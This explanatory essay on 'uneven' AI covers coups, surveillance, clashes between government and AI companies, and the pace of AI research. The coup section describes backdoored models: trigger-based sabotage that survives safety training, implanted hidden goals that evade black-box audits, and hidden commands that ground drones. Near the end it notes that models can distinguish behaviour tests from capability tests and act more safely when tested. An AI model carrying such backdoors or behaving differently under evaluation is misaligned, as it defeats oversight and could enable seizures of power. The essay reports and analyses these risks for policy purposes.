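| Clerks and officials | Do most office tasks reliably | Partly possible |
| Soldiers and police | Arrest people, hold buildings, maintain machines | People still do nearly all of it |
| Taxpayers | Do most paid work | AI does a small share |

Replacing taxpayers would take something close to AGI. Replacing soldiers might not, but it would take physical abilities that AI mostly lacks.

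AI may change which workers employers depend on without ending that dependence. A strike does little harm to an employer if AI can do all of the strikers' work. But if AI does 90% of the work and stops when the other 10% stops, the few people who do the rest can bargain harder than before. The electricians who keep a data center running are probably in a stronger bargaining position than they were in 2020.

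### Three routes to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a Forethought report, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Part of the reason is that a plot is easier to keep secret when it needs fewer people. Suppose a plot requires 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 0.004%. If AI reduced the number of people to 20, the chance would be about 82%, provided that the AI didn't report the plot either.

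Their first route is for a head of state to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. Replacing all of them would require robots that can patrol streets, guard prisoners and repair each other, as well as software that can run ministries. Drones can already kill soldiers but can't govern a city. Partial replacement could come sooner. If drones let 500 guards hold a capital that used to take 5,000, a leader would need only 500 willing people. But the rest of the army would also have drones and might use them against the guards.

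The second route is a hidden loyalty. Someone at an AI company could train a model to behave normally in tests but later serve that person, for example after an army installs the model in its weapons. Experiments have shown that parts of this are possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behavior.

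A model that took part in a coup would need much better judgment than this, since it would have to recognize the right moment and hide its purpose for years. But if the plotters supplied the judgment, a simple trigger might be enough. For example, a hidden command could ground all the drones of forces loyal to the government for a day without requiring general intelligence.

Auditors can sometimes find hidden goals in AI models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model with an implanted goal. Three teams could examine the model's internals and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only use the model as a customer would, and failed to find it. A government that buys AI without access to its internals is in roughly the fourth team's position.

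The third route is exclusive access. A few officials or executives could keep a powerful system to themselves and use its skills in hacking, strategy, persuasion or weapons design to gain power. This route seems the most relevant to uneven AI, because a system with one extreme skill could be valuable to plotters who had the other skills they needed. For example, someone who could read every minister's messages could blackmail some ministers and anticipate what the others would do.

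The lead would have to last long enough to use, and OpenAI came close to Mythos Preview's hacking skills within about a month. Hacking skills also don't make an army obey. But outsiders may not know what an unreleased model can do, as the December disclosure about encryption showed. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend giving several independent bodies access to the best systems. This conflicts with the usual advice to let as few people as possible use dangerous skills. One compromise is to keep a hacking model from the public but let a legislature's auditors, the courts' experts and rival agencies use it or inspect records of its use.

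### Surveillance

AI already exceeds people at some of the work of a secret police force, such as searching millions of photographs for one face, which no human could do. In a 2018 test by NIST, the US standards agency, the best face-recognition software searched a database of 26.6 million photographs and failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% for the best software in 2014. The photographs were mostly of good quality, and software does worse with blurred or partly hidden faces.

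Language models could do the same for text. If 10 million people each send 40 15-word messages a day, they write 6 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours can read 120,000 words, so reading everything would take 50,000 people. A cheap model, at 10 cents per million tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word), could read it all for about $800 a day.

The state would still have to act on what the model found. If the model flagged one in 10,000 of 400 million daily messages, it would produce 40,000 reports a day. If each officer could check ten reports a day, the state would need 4,000 officers to check them all, and more to make arrests.

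In China's Xinjiang region, software chose many of the people to be detained, but detaining them still took a very large number of people. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that a police system there combined data from cameras, checkpoints and phones, and flagged people for behavior such as using too much electricity. According to a leaked official bulletin, the system identified 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", their term for the detention camps. The region also advertised more than 90,000 security jobs in about a year.

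Some evidence suggests that surveillance also reduces protest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that Chinese local governments bought more face-recognition technology after unrest, and that places with more of it later had less unrest than would be expected from the weather and other conditions. Yet in November 2022 people in many Chinese cities protested against strict Covid rules. Surveillance made protesting more dangerous, because police used phone data and cameras to trace participants afterwards, but it didn't prevent the protests, and the government dropped most of the rules in December.

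Democracies have different obstacles, such as courts, but their governments can also buy data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. Tom's Hardware reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, raised concerns about the purchase of ordinary Americans' information. A purchased list of phone locations used to be of limited use because somebody had to study it. AI can do most of that work, so these purchases can become much more intrusive without any change in the law.

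### Companies that can refuse a government

A company that controls an important tool can limit what a government does with it. In 2022 Elon Musk declined Ukraine's request to extend SpaceX's satellite internet service toward Crimea to support an attack on Russian ships. AI companies now face similar choices. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

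The Pentagon responded by labeling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. In March, federal judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic. She wrote that the Pentagon could simply stop using Claude if it was worried about its chain of command, and that its measures appeared designed to punish the company. Anthropic won again in August. But the Pentagon had also applied the label under a second law, and on September 25 an appeals court upheld that second label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the ruling upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts.

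The dispute suggests that a company's refusal is a weak safeguard by itself. The Pentagon can buy AI from a competitor, and refusing may seriously hurt the company. Voters also did not choose Amodei to decide what the military may do. A law banning mass surveillance with AI would bind every supplier and every future president, and judges could enforce it.

### The Fable 5 export control

The government also showed in 2026 that it could switch off a company's best products. Anthropic had given its Mythos 5 model to selected users and released Fable 5, which has the same underlying abilities but more safeguards, to the public. On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic employees, because US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as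 an export.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic turned off both models for everyone that day to make sure it complied.

The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic said the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said this had revealed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without any trick. A senior official instead blamed the way the company had responded to the problem, in comments to Fox Business for *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

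In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* (James, 2026) reports that testing had confirmed that weaker models could do the same thing. In return, Anthropic agreed to search for security problems itself, tell the government about malicious use and help write standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company also promised to let federal authorities test new models before release. Bove points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong reason to settle the dispute.

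The test results suggest that the order did little for security, because anyone who lost Fable 5 could find the same flaws with another model. The order was more important as a demonstration of power. It shows that AI companies in the United States are far from independent of the state, even when they hold tools the state considers dangerous. Officials could cut off a product with hundreds of millions of users without a public hearing, and then choose which organizations got it back first. There is no evidence that anyone wanted exclusive access for political purposes, but this power would be useful to someone who did.

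The US government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to approved customers, and OpenAI did so. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) calls the result an "ad hoc regulatory environment". Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

### Voters and the proposed ban

On September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter law, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. According to their summary, it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

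The bill defines superintelligence more broadly than most researchers do. It covers AI that matches or exceeds people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which is closer to AGI and could arguably include systems that already exist. It separately covers any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. This second test doesn't require general ability, so it could apply to an AI that is strong only at the tasks needed to do this. The test would be hard to apply, because whether an AI could overthrow a government depends heavily on who is helping it.

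Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it faced long odds in the Republican Congress of the time. The Democrats' large victory in November improved the prospects for AI legislation in general. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 requiring the most powerful models to be tested and approved, though President Trump would have to sign it. This law would be much weaker than the proposed ban.

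AI was prominent in the campaign. The advocacy group Tech Oversight Project, in *The AI Election* (2026), counted 136 federal and state governors' races with advertisements about holding technology companies accountable. It found only two such advertisements by Democrats and their allies from 2020 to 2024. In an exit poll cited in Gage's *The AI factions* (2026), 56% of voters rated AI and data centers as at least a major factor in their choice. Hashim nevertheless thinks AI didn't decide most people's votes. The poll doesn't contradict this, since a voter can name several major factors and still choose the party they would have chosen anyway.

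The AI industry's campaign spending achieved little. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI campaign groups lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the money crypto and AI groups spent on competitive races went to losing candidates. Many of these candidates would probably have lost even if AI had not been an issue, because Republicans did badly nearly everywhere. Groups that want more safety rules or oppose the industry on populist grounds also outspent groups that favor light regulation, by $44.4 million to $27.9 million according to Gage's figures.

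Local votes on data centers are better evidence, because they concerned a single issue. Gage counts 41 measures in ten states, 40 of which went against the industry. AI companies may need fewer programmers, but they still need land, electricity and building permits, and local voters can withhold these. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data center capacity.

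### Whether people lose influence gradually

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process in which people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. Companies replace workers with AI because competitors do, and governments automate offices and police forces to save money or keep up with rivals. People then have less income to spend and fewer chances to strike or refuse orders. Companies that profit from AI use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which removes obstacles to further automation. People might remain well off for a while and still lose the ability to reverse these changes.

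How much AI weakens a government's financial reason to care about workers depends on how far it replaces them. Suppose a government takes 30% of income from work and 15% of other income. If workers receive 60% of all income, they provide 75% of its revenue. If their share falls to 45%, as in the extreme scenario for 2030 that Korinek and colleagues modeled, they still provide 62%. Their share would have to fall to about 14% before they provided only a quarter of revenue. A government would therefore keep most of its financial reason to care about workers until AI did most paid work. But AI that is superhuman at only some tasks could weaken people's ability to protest much sooner.

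Kulveit and colleagues compare such a future with "rentier states", which fund themselves from oil or similar income and so depend less on their citizens. The comparison is reasonable, but the evidence on oil is disputed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to hinder democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found in 2011 that growing dependence on oil didn't generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a government's financial independence from its citizens, though Norway's government still needs its citizens to run the state.

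Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out the ways society responds to slow it. People notice and organize, and displaced professionals may be better at this than the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811. Hollywood writers won limits on AI after a strike in 2023. Jedlička also suggests that the European Union's protections for workers could soften the shock, while the Chinese government could control both the technology and the public debate about it. Any loss of influence would then probably vary by country.

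This is a good objection to the idea of a smooth process, but resistance can fail. The machine-breakers lost, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help states predict and stop unrest. Conflict could also itself be a large upheaval. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by people expecting very advanced AI. Such a break could happen even if the AI never arrived.

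The events of 2026 favor Jedlička's view so far, since judges, voters and legislators all pushed back. But companies and the state still needed people for nearly everything, so these events can't show what would happen once that need was gone. Places that automate early would provide better evidence. Kulveit and colleagues' argument would look much stronger if cities that replaced many police officers and clerks with AI became less responsive to complaints and protests than similar cities that didn't. It would also gain support if companies found ways around the data center limits that voters approved, or if strikes failed more often in automated industries.

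The reply would be more convincing if those limits still held several years later, if governments obeyed court rulings about AI even when doing so hurt their interests, and if heavily automated countries kept competitive elections. Competition between states is a less certain safeguard. It may give people an alternative to a bad government, but Kulveit and colleagues also list it among the main reasons to automate. A country that wants to keep people in its police force and courts might therefore do best to require this by law while voters can still insist on it.

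## How long the uneven period might last and how much warning there would be

Laws and most other defenses against uneven AI take months or years to put in place. A common objection is that these defenses won't matter much. If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, people will adapt without a shock. If AI instead learns to improve itself, general superintelligence may arrive so soon that nobody notices the uneven systems that came before it. The first possibility depends on how quickly people adopt AI and the second on how quickly laboratories improve it, and in 2026 laboratories improved AI much faster than people adopted it.

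### Three possible orders of events

Forethought describes three paths. On the "silent intelligence explosion" path, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough lets it improve itself rapidly, so extremely advanced AI appears in a world much like today's. On the "turbocharged economy" path, AI speeds up growth and research, makes a few people very rich and leaves many others without work before it begins to improve itself rapidly. On the "epistemics first" path, AI first becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate.

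The order of these changes affects which preparations are worthwhile. If self-improvement comes first, society gets little practice with advanced AI, so Forethought would prepare to automate safety research and perhaps to coordinate a slowdown. If the economy changes first, governments may struggle to keep up with industry, and different groups may hold power by the time AGI arrives. If public reasoning changes first, leaders might understand their situation far better than anyone can today, which would make plans that need ambitious cooperation more realistic.

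Forethought doubts that AI development will follow anything close to the silent path, because current systems already seem close to the kinds that could cause important changes and because technology rarely improves in one large jump. An annotated version of the same article, *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, adds that self-improvement looks more gradual than some stories imply. People who think the uneven period hardly matters are assuming something close to the silent path.

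The events of 2026 don't fit any one path. AI research accelerated while employment and growth changed little, as on the silent path. But AI also had visible effects that year. It helped find weaknesses in encryption and was prominent in the midterm elections.

### Why adoption is slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish inventing new methods, such as language models, from developing products that use them. People and firms then have to adopt the products, and widespread use may require changes to companies, habits and laws. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a sudden advance in AI research need not cause sudden economic change.

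Electricity is their main historical example. Factories gained little from it for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Products that can hurt people also take a long time to develop. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers could collect experience on real roads only as fast as safety allowed. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to base its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

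The essay cites a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Surveys from late 2026 still show a large gap between trying AI and relying on it. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) show that about a quarter of US businesses use AI, compared with over 60% of computing and publishing firms. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit was flat at 37%.

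These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account well, at least for paid work. Adoption can be faster when AI is added to products people already use. People got spam filters in their email and AI summaries in their search results without having to look for or install them.

In the July lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. This seems right, because a hospital that buys a much better AI still has to reorganize its work and satisfy its regulators.

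The essay's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, which Narayanan and Kapoor made, is in more doubt. The statistical tie between bots and professional forecasters in the summer of 2026 doesn't refute it, but the professionals had been far ahead a year earlier.

### Harms that need only one user

Slow adoption protects people only from harms that require many adopters.

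| Harm | Who has to adopt the AI | What else limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment | Employers across the economy | Reorganizing work, and the tasks AI can't do |
| Mass surveillance | One government | Access to data, and police to act on it |
| War with autonomous drones | One army | Factories and batteries |
| Biological attack | One skilled group | Laboratory work and materials |
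| Attack on shared software | One group | Skill at the remaining steps |
| Theft by breaking encryption | One group | The cost of breaking each key |

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risks come mainly from using AI, not from developing it. That is true of every row, but in the last three, use by a single group could be enough to cause large upheaval. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and unusual pressures.

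Slow diffusion can make a software attack more harmful. The attacker needs only one copy of the AI to exploit a program that is already on millions of computers, but the defenders' repair has to spread to every hospital and bank. An attacker using AI could therefore disable a country's payment system even if AI has barely changed its economy.

### How AI research could speed itself up

The uneven period might be short because AI's strengths are useful for AI research, which consists largely of writing code, running experiments on computers and working out the mathematics of new methods. Current training methods improve AI most at this kind of work because the results are often easy to score. Superhuman skill at programming and mathematics, unlike superhuman skill at nursing, might therefore help researchers fix a system's weaknesses at everything else. In the extreme case, called recursive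 self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round of research.

How much this helps depends on the work that AI can't speed up. If AI makes a share s of research time k times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

For example, if 80% of the work runs 100 times faster, the whole job runs 1/(0.2 + 0.008), or about 4.8, times faster. Even if that 80% took no time, the whole job would run only 5 times faster.

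| Share of research time that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

This is the weak-link effect again, and it makes large gains on one task a poor guide to the total gain. Tom's Hardware reports that in an Anthropic test of how much models can speed up training code, the best result rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. If a project spent a tenth of its time waiting for such code, the 52-fold gain would make the project only 11% faster.

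The table also shows how quickly the situation could change near the end. If the remaining progress to general superintelligence would take ten years at the old pace, it would take about two years if AI speeds up 80% of the work (4.8 times the old pace), but only about seven months if AI speeds up 95% of it (16.8 times).

Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose each generation of AI doubles the speed of research, but each new generation takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before. If one generation takes 12 months, the next three take 9, 7 and 5 months. If each new generation instead takes three times as much work, the next three take 18, 27 and 40 months, and progress slows even though AI is helping. METR's *Notes* describe a July 2026 paper that models this feedback. Nobody has reliably measured both how much each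 generation speeds up research and how much more work the next one takes.

### What the 2026 measurements found

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may overstate Claude's share. If that 26% became instant and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would be only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the real effect could be larger.

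For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how quickly its models' scores on a range of tests were rising. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

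When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic described early signs of such contributions.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI can choose good experiments, a skill that many people expected to remain human for longer. Each of eight research problems came with a fixed budget of computing power. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, but the same separate coding agent ran the experiments every time, so a model couldn't score well just by programming well. A total of 24 human experts took part, and Sherburn compared each model with the best attempt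 by any of them.

The best expert needed 2.3 times as much computing power as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score. With a sample of only eight problems, the plausible range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. The models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores, after they had used the whole budget, did not start improving faster in the same way. The newest models seem to reach good results sooner, which is valuable when computing power is scarce, but they don't yet seem to reach much better ones.

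A third kind of evidence is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it on particular tasks. In November, Pachocki published OpenAI's record of this loss for 13 models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If the figures are natural logarithms, the probability a model typically gives the correct next piece of text used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

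AI may not have caused this change. LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and used computing power that it already had. The loss had barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits this account. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) adds that two broader measures of ability don't show the same break. The loss should fall more slowly again in 2027 if the change was a one-time recovery, but should keep falling fast if AI is driving it.

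Together, these measurements are good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research at the leading companies, probably by less than a factor of three, but they don't show an intelligence explosion.

### Which limits on self-improvement have weakened

The oldest objection, that AI didn't make skilled programmers faster at all, is now much weaker. In an early 2025 trial, METR found that experienced developers took 19% longer with AI than without it. In a February update, METR (2026) judged that developers were probably faster with AI by then, though the new data were weak and a pay cut for participants had changed who took part. By July, METR (2026) calculated that the eightfold rise in code per engineer at Anthropic implied that individual researchers were more than twice as productive, unless much of the new code was wordy or barely useful. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the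 eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain.

A better objection is that research has to wait for experiments, which need scarce computing power. If experiments take 40% of research time and AI makes everything else 100 times faster, research as a whole becomes only 2.5 times faster. If AI also chose experiments well enough to cut their computing time by a factor of 2.3, as in TasteVal, research would become 5.6 times faster. The limit still exists but is weaker than it looked in 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

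People still seem to be better at choosing what to study. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers would agree with each other an estimated 77% of the time. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions.

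These tests partly reward agreement with human researchers, so a model with unusual but excellent ideas could do badly. They also don't show how much the weakness matters, since a few good researchers could choose questions for thousands of AI agents. Large projects may be a more serious obstacle. In a July note, METR (2026) observed that agents do better than people on small research budgets and worse on large ones, because spending more on agents stops helping sooner than spending more on people.

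The 2026 evidence has weakened the argument about physical work the least. AI can find a better algorithm overnight, but new chips still need factories, and data centers need power lines and the consent of local voters. Progress on existing computers can still be rapid, but these physical needs limit how far it can go. For the same reason, a superhuman research system would not immediately have equally advanced robots, drones or laboratories.

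The uneven period will therefore probably last several more years, but it could end much sooner. In a simple model that METR published in February 2026, 99% of AI research is automated by around 2032, and the acceleration since then makes an earlier date more likely. Either way, the period has already lasted long enough to be noticed. Within eight months of 2026, AI agents took over simulated company networks, and people using AI found weaknesses in internet encryption.

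### Why average progress is a poor warning

The speed of progress doesn't show which dangerous skill will appear next, because a harmless year and a dangerous one can produce the same average gain. An index that averages scores on ten skills would rise from 50 to 55 if every skill improved by 5 points. It would rise by the same amount if nine skills stayed the same and the tenth, which might be finding software flaws, jumped from 40 to 90.

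Pretraining loss has the same weakness. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. OpenAI's models also became far more capable between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 with almost no change in loss, because the gains came from later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't measure this later stage. Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on limits to loss might slow overall progress, but it would have given no warning of these gains.

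Forecasters can also fail to foresee when AI will excel at a particular task. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) recalls that in 2022 a group of forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that level in July 2025.

### What capability thresholds can do

Developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous skill at which they promise to add safeguards or restrict access. These thresholds usually cover biological weapons, hacking and the automation of AI research. Developers test each new model for these skills and try to set a warning line well below the level they consider dangerous.

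The warning lasts only as long as AI takes to get from the warning line to the danger line. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can do hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours, and the developer's warning line is 10 hours. Williams cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can do has doubled every three to four months since 2024. At four months per doubling, the two doublings from 10 to 40 hours would give eight months of warning. But Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Claude Mythos Preview represented more than eight months of normal progress in two months. With a jump that large, the first model to cross the warning line might already be dangerous.

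Tests can also become too easy to give any warning. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It lowered its confidence in this judgment because its most concrete tests no longer registered further gains, according to Benzinga (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version than in the public one, and considered it plausible that its research had more than doubled in speed.

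Outside reviewers caught some of these problems. METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's February report, agreeing that the risk was very low but judging the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

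METR published that review on November 5, almost four months after the date it covered. At the recent pace, the length of task that the best models could do may have doubled by then. Such reviews are still valuable because the public would otherwise have only the company's claims, but they would be much more useful as warnings if reviewers could publish within weeks and companies could not redact the main evidence. *Notes* also lists a METR finding that recent models are getting better at distinguishing tests of their behavior from tests of their abilities. A model that recognizes a behavior test may act more safely during it than it would elsewhere.

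Thresholds also cover only dangers that someone has thought of. A test for hacking might not reveal that a model can break encryption or detect a submarine in old sonar recordings. Developers could identify more of these dangers by asking navies, banks and cryptographers what they fear most, though some would have to reveal secrets to answer.

### How much time defenders gain

Whether a warning comes early enough depends on how long the repair takes. A head start of a few months, like the one after Mythos Preview, is enough to protect a browser that updates itself, and perhaps most banks. It is far too short to replace old hospital equipment, the internet's encryption or missile submarines. Governments have to start repairs this slow before any test shows a dangerous skill, and accept that some of the preparation may prove unnecessary.

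A developer can also give more warning by pausing development. Pachocki suggests that companies stop at agreed limits until they can better understand and monitor their models. But Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic would slow down or pause only if its leading rivals verifiably did the same, on the grounds that a halt by one company would only change who leads. Without such an agreement, companies can use thresholds to decide when to add safeguards, but this gives everyone else little extra time.
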